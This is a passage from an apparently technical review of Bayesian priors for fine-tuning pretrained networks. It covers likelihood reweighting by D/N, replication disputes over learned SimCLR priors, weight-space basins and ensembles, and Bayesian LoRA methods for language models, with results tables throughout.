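λ = σ² + ‖w̄ − w₀‖² / F

where w̄ is the mean of q over the backbone and F is the number of backbone weights. This is the average squared distance from the pretrained weights, including the spread of q. If 23 million weights have moved a total distance of 5 and σ² is negligible, λ is about 10⁻⁶.

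The trouble is that the KL term sums over millions of weights and the likelihood over perhaps a thousand examples. Harvey and colleagues prove the effect in a linear regression model with P weights and n observations. Take 20 observations, noise variance 0.01, and features scaled so that the prior variance of the function is 1. Their formula for the best shared variance then becomes

σ² = P / (2,000 + P)

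With P = 1,024 this variance is 0.34, and with a million weights it is 0.998, almost equal to the prior variance of 1. Twenty observations can constrain at most 20 directions, and in all the others the correct posterior is the prior. Since q has a single variance for all the weights, the unconstrained directions determine it, and the weights that matter become almost as random as those that do not. Each prediction then has a random error with a standard deviation of about 1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

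Training can reduce the KL penalty to zero even more easily by leaving the backbone's mean at the pretrained weights, setting the head's mean to zero, and making λ and τ equal to σ². In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 images, the KL term approached zero during training while the likelihood did not visibly improve.

### Multiplying the likelihood by D/N

The remedy of Harvey and colleagues is to multiply the likelihood term by κ, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. They write this as D/N; here it is P/n. The objective becomes

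κ E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p), with κ = P/n

Dividing the new objective by P gives the average log-likelihood per example minus the average KL divergence per weight. In the regression example, the best variance is now 1/101, or about 0.01, for any number of weights.

For the 50-layer network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, κ is about 23,000. Harvey and colleagues compared two approximate posteriors, one trained with the ordinary ELBO and one with the new objective. The first classified 28.6% of test images correctly and the second 87.3%, yet the ordinary ELBO was higher for the less accurate posterior at every prior width shown. A tighter bound that averages 50 samples was also higher for the less accurate posterior, so modestly improving the approximation does not solve the problem.

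A run with the new objective takes about as long as ordinary training. Only the learning rate still has to be searched, over four candidates, so the total time falls from 88.5 hours to 2.2 for L2-SP and from 148.7 hours to 2.4 for the learned covariance. The Laplace method took 4.7 hours for L2-SP. The new objective took 2.6 hours, compared with about 16 for the smaller grid search from 2024.

The next table gives test accuracy for the 50-layer network, averaged over three training sets. All three priors start from supervised ImageNet weights, and "D/N" marks the new objective.

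| Target task | Images | Zero-centred, grid | Zero-centred, D/N | L2-SP, grid | L2-SP, D/N | Learned covariance, grid | Learned covariance, D/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 67.7% | 62.3% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 87.7% | 87.1% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 97.0% | 92.9% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
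| Flowers | 510 | 86.4% | 81.6% | 86.1% | 84.5% | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 92.8% | 90.0% | 93.2% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| Pets | 370 | 87.6% | 83.2% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| Pets | 3,441 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 92.9% |

For the two pretrained priors, the new objective usually comes within about half a point of grid search, though it loses more than a point on flowers. For the zero-centred prior it loses up to 5.4 points, so it is a poor basis for comparing priors. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, for example, L2-SP beats the zero-centred prior by 3.9 points under the new objective but by only 0.3 after a grid search. When the new objective sets λ, the learned covariance performs about the same as L2-SP, except for a gain of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images.

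Results with other networks were mostly similar. ConvNeXt-Tiny with L2-SP stayed within about 1.5 points of grid search on every task and beat it by 1.6 points on the smaller pets dataset. A vision transformer gained two points on 100 CIFAR-10 images but lost 5.3 on the smaller flowers dataset. On news articles in four categories, the new objective improved BERT's results by 1.0 to 2.7 points at all four dataset sizes. With the SimCLR prior, the method did well on CIFAR-10 but lost about five points on each flowers dataset and six on the larger pets dataset.

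### Whether reweighting breaks Bayes' rule

Multiplying the log-likelihood by κ raises the likelihood to the power κ, but Bayes' rule contains no such power. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that for a classifier, the result is no longer a probability distribution over the classes. For example, squaring class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to only 0.68. The paper instead keeps the standard likelihood and changes the prior, and achieves performance similar to cold posteriors.

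In the 2024 version, Harvey and colleagues gave two arguments for the change. The first is that the objective is still a lower bound on the log evidence, because the log probability of a class label is never positive and multiplying it by κ can only lower it. This is true but weak support, because subtracting any positive number from the ELBO also gives a lower bound, and the λ that maximizes a loose bound need not be a good one. The argument also fails for continuous outcomes, whose densities can exceed one.

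Their second argument is that the objective treats the data as κ copies of the training set. This describes the formula accurately, but the copies add no information. With κ = P/n, the likelihood always has the weight of P examples, so 100 photographs count as much in total as 50,000.

Raising the likelihood to a power greater than one is correct in some models. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Laurence Aitchison, 2020) derives such a power from exact inference in a model of curated labels, where the power equals the number of labellers who had to agree. An image dataset could plausibly have required three labellers to agree, but not 23,000. Immer and colleagues also raised the likelihood to a power when they used data augmentation, but that power was only five.

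Wilson and Izmailov defend tempering more broadly. They argue that if the modeller believes the model is wrong, a posterior that reflects this belief is closer to the true posterior than one that ignores it. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* adds that a tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior under a different likelihood and prior, both of which depend on the temperature. These defences only partly apply here. The regression proof assumes that the model is right and attributes the fault to the overly simple shape of q. Also, the statistical methods for misspecified models that Harvey and colleagues review generally use powers below one, which reduce the influence of the data.

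Reweighting might also be justified without aiming to approximate a posterior. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) points out that Bayesian inference does not readily guarantee good predictions on new data, and that such a guarantee requires a generalisation bound, for example from PAC-Bayes theory. PAC-Bayes bounds also trade fit against KL divergence, and the weight on the fit need not be one. They could support reweighting in principle, but Harvey and colleagues do not derive D/N from such a bound and say that the choice needs more theoretical support.

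The objection matters least when the goal is a single network. Maximising

κ log p(D | w) − ‖w − w₀‖² / 2λ

gives the same weights as maximising the ordinary log-likelihood with a prior variance of κλ. With κ = 23,000 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the equivalent prior has a variance of 0.023, or a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the spread of q is small, its mean is close to a MAP estimate under an ordinary Gaussian prior, and the new objective is in effect a fast way to choose that prior's width. Harvey and colleagues found that predicting with the mean alone was about as accurate as averaging ten samples.

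The objection is more serious when the predicted probabilities or the spread of the posterior matters. In the regression test, the new objective underestimated the uncertainty away from the data. In the image tests with L2-SP and the 50-layer network, grid search had the lower NLL in seven of the eight rows of the table. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two methods differed by 0.3 points in accuracy, but the NLL was 0.15 with grid search and 0.24 with the new objective. Some of this gap may arise because grid search chose its settings by validation likelihood, which is what NLL measures.

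## Whether pretrained priors beat ordinary fine-tuning

Standard fine-tuning already starts from the pretrained weights, so a pretrained prior is worth using only if it provides a benefit beyond that starting point. A fair comparison requires tuning both methods equally well. In 2022 Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported large gains from the prior. Two years later Harvey and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same pretrained weights, and most of the gain disappeared.

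### The original results

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested a 50-layer residual network on four classification targets, with five runs for each setting. They compared standard fine-tuning with a single MAP estimate and an average over ten posterior samples, both using their SWAG prior. They also averaged ten separately fine-tuned networks to check whether any ensemble of that size would do as well. The table gives test errors with SimCLR weights.

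| Target task | Images | Fine-tuning | Ensemble | MAP with prior | Samples with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 61.0% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 32.3% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.2% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 45.5% | 44.0% | 41.1% | 37.3% |
| Flowers | 100 | 66.0% | 56.8% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Flowers | 1,000 | 8.7% | 8.5% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
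| Pets | 100 | 55.7% | 55.7% | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Pets | 1,000 | 25.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 21.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, the prior cut a single network's error by ten percentage points, and each error rate had a standard error of about one point. A single MAP estimate beat the ensemble in every comparison, with a tenth of the computation at prediction time. The gain shrank with more target data. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the error was 4.2% for the MAP estimate and 4.4% for fine-tuning.

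Averaging over samples did not reduce error without the pretrained prior. With a zero-centred prior and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average had an error of 44.9%, worse than a single fine-tuned network, but its NLL was better. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude from this that fine-tuned networks can be badly overconfident. Sampling with the pretrained prior gave the best NLL and calibration of the methods they compared.

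These averages may not come from the ordinary posterior. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose the sampling temperature from eight values between 1 and 10⁻⁸, and for image segmentation they fixed it at 2 × 10⁻⁸. At such low temperatures, samples from one chain stay very close to a peak of the posterior, so averaging over five chains is more like averaging several MAP estimates than averaging over the whole posterior.

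They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected by a procedure similar to CIFAR-10's. Every method did much worse there. With 1,000 training images, the error was 52.0% for fine-tuning, 48.0% for the MAP estimate and 43.0% for the sampled average. The prior still helped, but it lowered a single network's error by four points, compared with ten on the original test images.

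In segmentation, sampling with the SimCLR prior raised the overlap between predicted and true regions on the Pascal VOC photographs from 73.2% to 74.2%. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, it raised the overlap from 75.5% for the fine-tuned baseline to 76.5%. Another table in the paper lists that same baseline as 73.2%, which repeats the Pascal figure and is probably a copying error. With a 101-layer network and a prior from supervised pretraining, the gains were 0.7 points on Pascal and 0.6 on Cityscapes.

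### A replication with a different baseline

Špendl and Pirc (2023), in *[Re] Easy Bayesian Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, repeated part of the study on the flowers dataset, using about 310 hours on a desktop graphics card. They confirmed that the learned prior beat a zero-centred one and that performance depended on the prior scale factor as the original paper described. They could not reproduce the benefit of adding more directions to the covariance or the advantage of sampling over ordinary training. Some of the original settings were missing, and Špendl and Pirc received no reply when they asked about them.

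Harvey and colleagues point out that Špendl and Pirc's baseline was a network trained from scratch on the flowers. The comparison therefore combined the effect of the prior with that of the pretrained starting point, which almost everyone agrees is large. Špendl and Pirc also kept the initial learning rate and weight decay fixed. So although they confirmed that the learned prior works, it may add nothing to standard fine-tuning.

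### The same weights with separate tuning

Harvey and colleagues had planned to test whether the reported gains carried over to medical images, but found that standard fine-tuning did far better than the original paper had reported. They used the same type of network and the released SimCLR weights and covariance, but tuned every method separately on every training set. They used three training sets for each dataset size, so their results also show how much performance depends on the choice of images.

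The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for single networks from both studies. "Learned" stands for the prior with the learned covariance.

| Images | Fine-tuning, 2022 | Learned, 2022 | Fine-tuning, 2024 | L2-SP, 2024 | Learned, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4% | 24.1% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 39.0% | 50.7% | 56.2% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 73.2% | 80.9% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
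| 10,000 | 89.1% | 91.1% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

With 1,000 images, fine-tuning did 17.7 points better in the second study than in the first, while the learned prior did 10.3 points better, so the gap between them fell from 10.0 points to 2.6. The higher fine-tuning result is credible because Kaplun and colleagues had independently reached almost 80% with the same type of network and supervised ImageNet weights.

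The remaining 2.6 points are probably not due to the choice of training images. Accuracy over the three training sets ranged from 83.3% to 83.9% with the learned prior and from 78.2% to 82.8% with fine-tuning, so the worst result with the prior beat the best from fine-tuning. By contrast, the L2-SP results all fell within the range for fine-tuning.

Harvey and colleagues added two target datasets to the flowers and pets. One has 100 types of aircraft. The other, HAM10000, consists of skin lesions photographed through a surface microscope. They sorted the lesions into moles, melanomas, benign keratoses and everything else. The lesion rows give AUROC, and the other rows give accuracy.

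| Target task | Images | Labels per class | Fine-tuning | L2-SP | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 1 | 31.1% | 19.2% | 28.8% |
| Flowers | 510 | 5 | 78.9% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 10 | 87.9% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Pets | 37 | 1 | 17.3% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Pets | 370 | 10 | 54.8% | 55.5% | 57.4% |
| Pets | 3,441 | 93 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1 | 2.6% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
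| Aircraft | 500 | 5 | 22.5% | 25.9% | 24.5% |
| Aircraft | 1,000 | 10 | 40.6% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Aircraft | 5,000 | 50 | 85.7% | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| Skin lesions | 100 | 25 on average | 0.781 | 0.780 | 0.787 |
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 250 on average | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.866 |

For datasets with 5 to 300 labels per class, Harvey and colleagues describe the gains over fine-tuning as negative or negligible on flowers and skin lesions, modest on CIFAR-10 and pets, and substantial on aircraft. Their results also show a small, fairly consistent advantage. In the two tables' 13 comparisons with more than one label per class, L2-SP is ahead of fine-tuning in 11, level in one and behind by 0.1 points in one, counting 0.01 of AUROC as a point. Its median advantage is 0.7 points. The learned covariance is also ahead in 11, with a median advantage of 0.6 points, but it is behind by 1.0 and 1.5 points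 in the other two.

### Aircraft, and one label per class

The gain on aircraft with 1,000 images is the only one in the second study as large as those originally claimed. L2-SP scored between 50.0% and 52.6% across the three training sets, and fine-tuning scored between 39.8% and 41.8%, so an unlucky draw of images cannot explain the difference. But the gain was 3.4 points with 500 images and 0.2 points with 5,000.

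A prior should help most when the data are informative enough to learn from but still leave much undetermined, and ten labels per class may be that point for aircraft. This fits the earlier experiments on the full aircraft dataset, where L2-SP did slightly worse than weight decay. The tuning may also have contributed to the gain. Harvey and colleagues tried only four learning rates, each ten times the next, so one of them might happen to suit one method much better than another. They expect a finer grid to improve their results. A gain at one size of one dataset is a weak basis for predicting results on a new target unless it is repeated on other fine-grained targets.

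With one label per class, the pretrained priors did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on pets, and L2-SP did worse on flowers. Poor tuning probably explains much of this. Each of the 37 breeds had only one photograph, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the photographs to choose the settings. They therefore judged the settings on breeds the network had not been trained on. The likelihood of those labels is highest when the network makes no confident predictions, which favours settings that barely train it.

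The NLL figures support this explanation. A classifier that gives all 37 breeds equal probability has an NLL of log 37, or 3.61. Both pretrained priors scored 3.62, so their predictions were on average no more informative than equal probabilities. Fine-tuning scored 3.33. On CIFAR-10 with ten images, L2-SP scored 2.31, and equal probabilities would give 2.30. These results are a reason for caution about tuning with almost no labels, but they don't show that the pretrained weights were a bad centre for the prior.

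### Skin lesions and predicted probabilities

The lesion dataset is the closest to the dermatologist's clinic. With 100 training photographs, the three methods differed by less than 0.01 in average AUROC, while each method's AUROC varied by about 0.08 from one training set to another. For a clinic with so few images, the choice of photographs would affect performance more than the choice of prior.

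The predicted probabilities were also poor. About 67% of the lesions are moles, and the other three classes make up roughly 11% each. A classifier that ignored the photograph and always predicted these frequencies would have an NLL of about 1.0 on a test set with the same mix. With 100 training images, fine-tuning and L2-SP both scored 1.16 and the learned covariance scored 1.35. With 1,000 images, all three methods did better than the fixed frequencies. L2-SP was the best at 0.83, followed by the learned covariance at 0.89 and fine-tuning at 0.90.

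On some other targets, the priors improved the probabilities more clearly than the accuracy:

| Target task | Images | NLL, fine-tuning | NLL, L2-SP | NLL, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Pets | 3,441 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Aircraft | 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

On the full pets dataset, the learned covariance raised accuracy by only 0.3 points but cut the NLL by 12%. Accuracy alone would understate the prior's value to someone who needs to know how far to trust each prediction. However, the prior that gives the best probabilities varies across rows of the results table.

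### Why the two studies disagree

Harvey and colleagues corrected two errors in the released code that affected the learned prior: the covariance was scaled wrongly, and extra weight decay penalised the backbone a second time. In the one-weight example, where the data suggest 2.0 and the right value is assumed to be 1.8, the helpful prior N(1.6, 0.25) gives an estimate of 1.68. Adding a second penalty from N(0, 1) changes the estimate to (6.4 + 0 + 2.0)/6 = 1.4, which is further from the right value. The extra decay therefore probably made the learned prior perform worse. Neither error can explain why the fine-tuning baseline was so weak, because fine-tuning does not use the learned prior.

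A more plausible explanation is how the two groups tuned the baseline. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues divided each weight-decay setting by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001, a setting of 0.0001 becomes a coefficient of 0.1. Each training step then multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, which cancels the division, so the weights shrink by the same fraction per step at any learning rate. At low learning rates this could erase pretrained features faster than training on the target data restores them. Their grid also included a setting of zero weight decay, so a careful search could have avoided the problem. Nobody has measured how much it mattered.

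The studies also differed in smaller ways. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report 30,000 training steps on the target tasks, but don't make clear whether this applied to single networks. Harvey and colleagues used 6,000. The original study's released code clipped large gradients, which made little difference when Harvey and colleagues tried it. The code also flipped training images upside down for some datasets. For the flowers dataset, the original study chose its settings using the dataset's own validation set of 1,020 labelled photographs, even when training on far fewer. Harvey and colleagues object that nobody with 100 labelled images would have ten times as many to spare for validation.

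They suspect that careful tuning of every method explains most of the improvement in fine-tuning. They could not confirm this because the released code does not specify which images went into each training set or how the original search chose its settings. The two studies thus disagree about how well the fine-tuning baseline performs, not about whether the prior works, since in both a single network with the learned covariance usually beat a fine-tuned one.

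Other parts of the original claim remain untested. Harvey and colleagues did not check whether sampling adds as much as the first study reported. They used only one network design, one source task and one released covariance with five directions. A source closer to the target, such as a large collection of other medical images, might make the prior more useful.

### Whether the prior aligns training and test loss

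Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute the gains to the shape of the training objective. The loss on a few hundred training images has its minimum at different weights from the loss on all the images the network might be given, which a large test set approximates. Starting from good weights helps training find one of the better minima, but a pretrained prior changes the objective itself and, they argue, moves its minimum closer to that of the test loss. They illustrate this with two schematic curves rather than measured losses.

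Their main direct evidence is the perturbation test, in which moving the weights along the prior's leading directions did little harm on CIFAR-10. That test does not compare the training objective with the test loss, so it cannot show that the prior brings the minima of the two closer together.

Harvey and colleagues tried to measure the distance between the minima. They trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with and without the learned prior, and drew a straight line from each resulting network to one trained on the full dataset. Along each line they plotted the training objective and the test loss, then measured how far the trained network was from the point with the lowest test loss. The distance was smaller with the prior for one of three training sets, about the same for another, and smaller without the prior for the third.

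They conclude that the evidence for better alignment is less decisive than it looks in the drawing. Three training sets are also too few to refute the hypothesis, since a good prior improves alignment only on average. In the one-weight example with the helpful prior, suppose the right value is 1.8. If the data alone give an estimate of 2.0, the prior reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.12. If they give 1.9, the prior increases the error from 0.1 to 0.14. The prior makes the estimate worse in about 13% of possible datasets, although it cuts the average squared error by a factor of fifteen. An experiment with three datasets would include at least one where the prior makes the estimate worse about a third of the time.

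The distances in these plots are also a poor guide to accuracy. On the same target with 1,000 images, every network with the learned prior was more accurate than every fine-tuned one, yet the distances favoured the prior in only one case of three. Distance counts a step in a harmless direction as much as a step in a damaging one, a difference the learned covariance is supposed to capture. Each plot also follows only one direction among more than 23 million. The alignment hypothesis could still be right, but neither the perturbation test nor the interpolation plots establishes it.

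### Fine-tuned networks stay in one basin

The small gains have a simpler explanation, which is that standard fine-tuning already stays close to the pretrained weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of networks from the same ImageNet weights on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They then mixed the weights of each pair in varying proportions:

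w(t) = (1 − t) w₁ + t w₂, with t between 0 and 1

The line between two good networks usually passes through a bad one, which researchers call a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some networks on the line did slightly better than either end. They say the fine-tuned networks lie in the same basin, a region of low loss that contains the lines between its points. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights.

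Distances in weight space show a similar pattern. On photographs, two fine-tuned networks were 193 units apart and each was about 165 from the pretrained weights, while two networks trained from scratch were 815 apart. Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions, so if the fine-tuned networks had moved in unrelated directions, they would have ended about 165 × √2 = 233 apart. They therefore shared some of their movement, but much of it differed from run to run. A penalty on the distance from w₀ restrains this accidental movement as well as the useful part.

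Pairs of fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes and had similar features. The images that a fine-tuned network got wrong and a network trained from scratch got right were mostly ambiguous. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network has the stronger prior and is harder to adapt. They use "prior" loosely, since their training objective contained no pretrained prior, but starting from pretrained weights does confine training to one region. This is also the main effect of a Gaussian centred on those weights, so adding an explicit prior can improve only the choice of weights within that region.

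Some of the benefit of pretraining may be impossible to get from any penalty. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the network had been reusing visual features. But pretrained networks learned much faster even when the blocks were single pixels, which Neyshabur and colleagues attribute to low-level statistics of the data. This easier optimisation comes from the starting point, so a penalty on the final weights would probably not add to it.

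The exact centre of the prior may not matter much. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from weights saved at different stages of pretraining and found that earlier weights could work as well as the final ones. Accuracy on the source task jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped, but weights from just before and just after each jump transferred about equally well. They suggest that the weights enter their final basin some time before pretraining ends. A prior narrow enough to distinguish between two points in that basin would encode a difference that is irrelevant to the target task.

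### Sampling compared with tuned ensembles

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues got their strongest results by averaging over samples, but Harvey and colleagues mostly matched or beat those results with tuned single networks. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the sampled average reached 78.4% accuracy and tuned fine-tuning reached 80.9%. With 100 images, the figures were 56.9% and 56.2%. The sampled average was clearly ahead only with ten images, at 26.2% against 22.0%, and fine-tuning results there ranged from 13.2% to 26.7%. Better tuning might also raise the sampled average, so this comparison does not show that sampling is useless.

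A fair test would compare a tuned sampler with a tuned ensemble, since both train several networks and average their predictions. Harvey and colleagues left this comparison to future work, but expected ensembles to improve on their single networks. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had argued that ensembles are poorly suited to transfer learning, because members that start from the same weights stay in the same basin and make similar predictions.

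In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) examined this problem using the complete target datasets and tuned fine-tuning hyperparameters. The second target dataset is SUN-397, which contains scenes in 397 classes. They pretrained five residual networks of the same design using BYOL, a method that needs no labels. They built one kind of ensemble by fine-tuning a single pretrained network five times, and another by fine-tuning each of the five once. They also proposed StarSSE, which fine-tunes one network normally and then trains the other members from it at a higher learning rate, so that they spread out inside the basin. For SWAG and the Laplace approximation, they fitted a Gaussian around one fine-tuned network and sampled five members from it.

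| Source of the five networks | CIFAR-100 | SUN-397 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from one pretrained network | 87.3% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuning from five pretrained networks | 88.1% | 67.0% |
| StarSSE | 87.6% | 66.4% |
| SWAG around one fine-tuned network | 87.0% | 65.8% |
| Laplace around one fine-tuned network | 86.0% | 64.4% |

Sampling from a Gaussian at the end of fine-tuning did no better than repeating the fine-tuning. But these networks did not have a pretrained prior, so the results do not directly contradict the gains from sampling that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found.

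Results from Sadrtdinov and colleagues cast doubt on the ensemble baseline used by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. On all of CIFAR-100 with supervised ImageNet weights, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported 82.6% accuracy for an ensemble and 82.8% for averaging predictions over sampled weights. With the same type of network and pretraining, Sadrtdinov and colleagues reached 85.7% with an ensemble of five members fine-tuned from one pretrained network. Some of the 3.1-point difference between the ensembles may come from the particular pretrained weights, but it is far larger than the 0.2-point advantage reported for sampling.

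Another experiment by Sadrtdinov and colleagues supports the idea behind a pretrained prior. They used snapshot ensembles, which repeatedly raise the learning rate to move the weights, then lower it to record another network. Each cycle took the weights further from their pretrained values. Training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum, while the test accuracy of the individual networks fell, most sharply when they left the basin. The researchers conclude that the networks were overfitting the target data and losing what pretraining had given them. They suspect this happens because the training objective ignores the source task, which a pretrained prior would take into account. Normal fine-tuning stops well before the weights move that far, so the prior has less damage to prevent.

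Separate pretraining was the most effective source of diversity in the table. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, had already found that differences in pretraining are a good source of diversity when the target dataset is small. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute unless suitable pretrained networks already exist. A Gaussian prior from one pretrained network cannot replace it, because the Gaussian describes the source loss only around a single set of weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues expect such a prior to work only inside the basin and call for methods that account for the source loss beyond it.

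## Priors for fine-tuning large pretrained models

Language models can be hundreds of times larger than the image networks in these comparisons. Ten posterior samples for a model with seven billion weights would take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and few users have the computing resources to fine-tune all the weights even once. Most people adapt such models by training a much smaller set of parameters, and the Bayesian methods for large models put priors on those parameters.

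### The prior implied by a low-rank update

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns an update to it that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + UV

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, U is 4,096 × K and V is K × 4,096, where K is the rank of the update. With K = 8, U and V together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Either U or V starts at zero, so W equals W₀ when training begins.

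If every entry of U and V has an independent N(0, σ²) prior, the product UV has mean zero, so the prior on W is centred at the pretrained matrix W₀. Ordinary weight decay on the factors therefore pulls the layer towards its pretrained weights. Matrices without an update stay at their pretrained values, as if their prior had zero variance.

The entry of UV in row i and column j is

Uᵢ₁V₁ⱼ + Uᵢ₂V₂ⱼ + … + UᵢₖVₖⱼ, with k = K in the last term

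Each product has mean zero and variance σ² × σ² = σ⁴. The K products are independent, so their variances add up to Kσ⁴. With K = 8 and σ = 0.1, a weight has a standard deviation of 0.028 around its pretrained value. Increasing K to 32 with the same σ doubles the standard deviation to 0.057.

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) also prove in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* that different entries of UV are uncorrelated. The prior therefore has the same means, variances and correlations as the Gaussian prior corresponding to L2-SP on the adapted matrices, with variance Kσ⁴ in every direction. It isn't Gaussian itself, because entries in the same row of UV depend on one another through a shared row of U, and extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian, especially at low rank.

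The LoRA prior and L2-SP also give different MAP penalties. In the two-weight network, Gaussian priors on both weights amounted to a penalty on the absolute value of their product. Similarly, for a given matrix update, the smallest possible value of (‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)/2 is the sum of the update's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. L2-SP penalises the sum of their squares. Among updates with the same L2-SP penalty, the LoRA prior therefore favours those concentrated in a few directions.

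*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) states the implied prior on W as a Gaussian centred on W₀. It treats only one factor as random, because random values in both would make the early training steps very noisy. The covariance of the prior on W depends on the other factor, which is learned from the target labels, so this prior changes during training even though the prior on the random factor is fixed in advance.

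### Laplace-LoRA

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, the first Bayesian method designed for LoRA parameters. The method fine-tunes the model in the usual way, then uses a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to fit a Gaussian posterior around the trained LoRA factors. To make predictions, it replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in those factors. For LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the posterior covers about six million parameters.

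Laplace-LoRA applies the prior only after training, so the prior affects the spread of the posterior but not the trained weights. Accuracy therefore hardly changes, but the predicted probabilities can change a great deal. After fine-tuning on the smaller version of WinoGrande, a task in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence, LLaMA2-7B had an accuracy of 67.4% and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 3.15. With Laplace-LoRA, these were 67.3% and 0.60. A classifier that made the same choices but always gave them a probability of 67% would have an NLL of 0.63, so most of the improvement came from removing extreme overconfidence, and little from distinguishing doubtful answers from safe ones.

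Much simpler methods can also remove overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides the network's class scores by a single number, chosen on held-out labels, and involves no posterior. (It is unrelated to the posterior temperature in the cold posterior experiments.) Yang and colleagues compared the two after setting aside a fifth of the training data:

| Task | NLL, fine-tuning | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, Laplace-LoRA | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, Laplace-LoRA |
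|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 12.8% | 7.8% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Science questions, hard | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| Science questions, easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Laplace-LoRA had a slightly better negative log-likelihood in every comparison, but fitting a single number gave most of the gain. Laplace-LoRA's practical advantage is that it can set its prior precision (one over the variance) using the marginal likelihood, without held-out labels.

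### Variational LoRA

Variational methods learn the spread of the factors during training, so the prior can also affect where the weights end up. BLoB learns the spread of one factor. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, learn the spread of both with the IVON optimiser, which replaces the usual AdamW and takes about as long to run. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on six question-answering tasks, and the table gives averages over those tasks. "Mean" is a single network at the centre of the posterior, and "samples" is an average over ten networks.

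| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, samples | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON, samples | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

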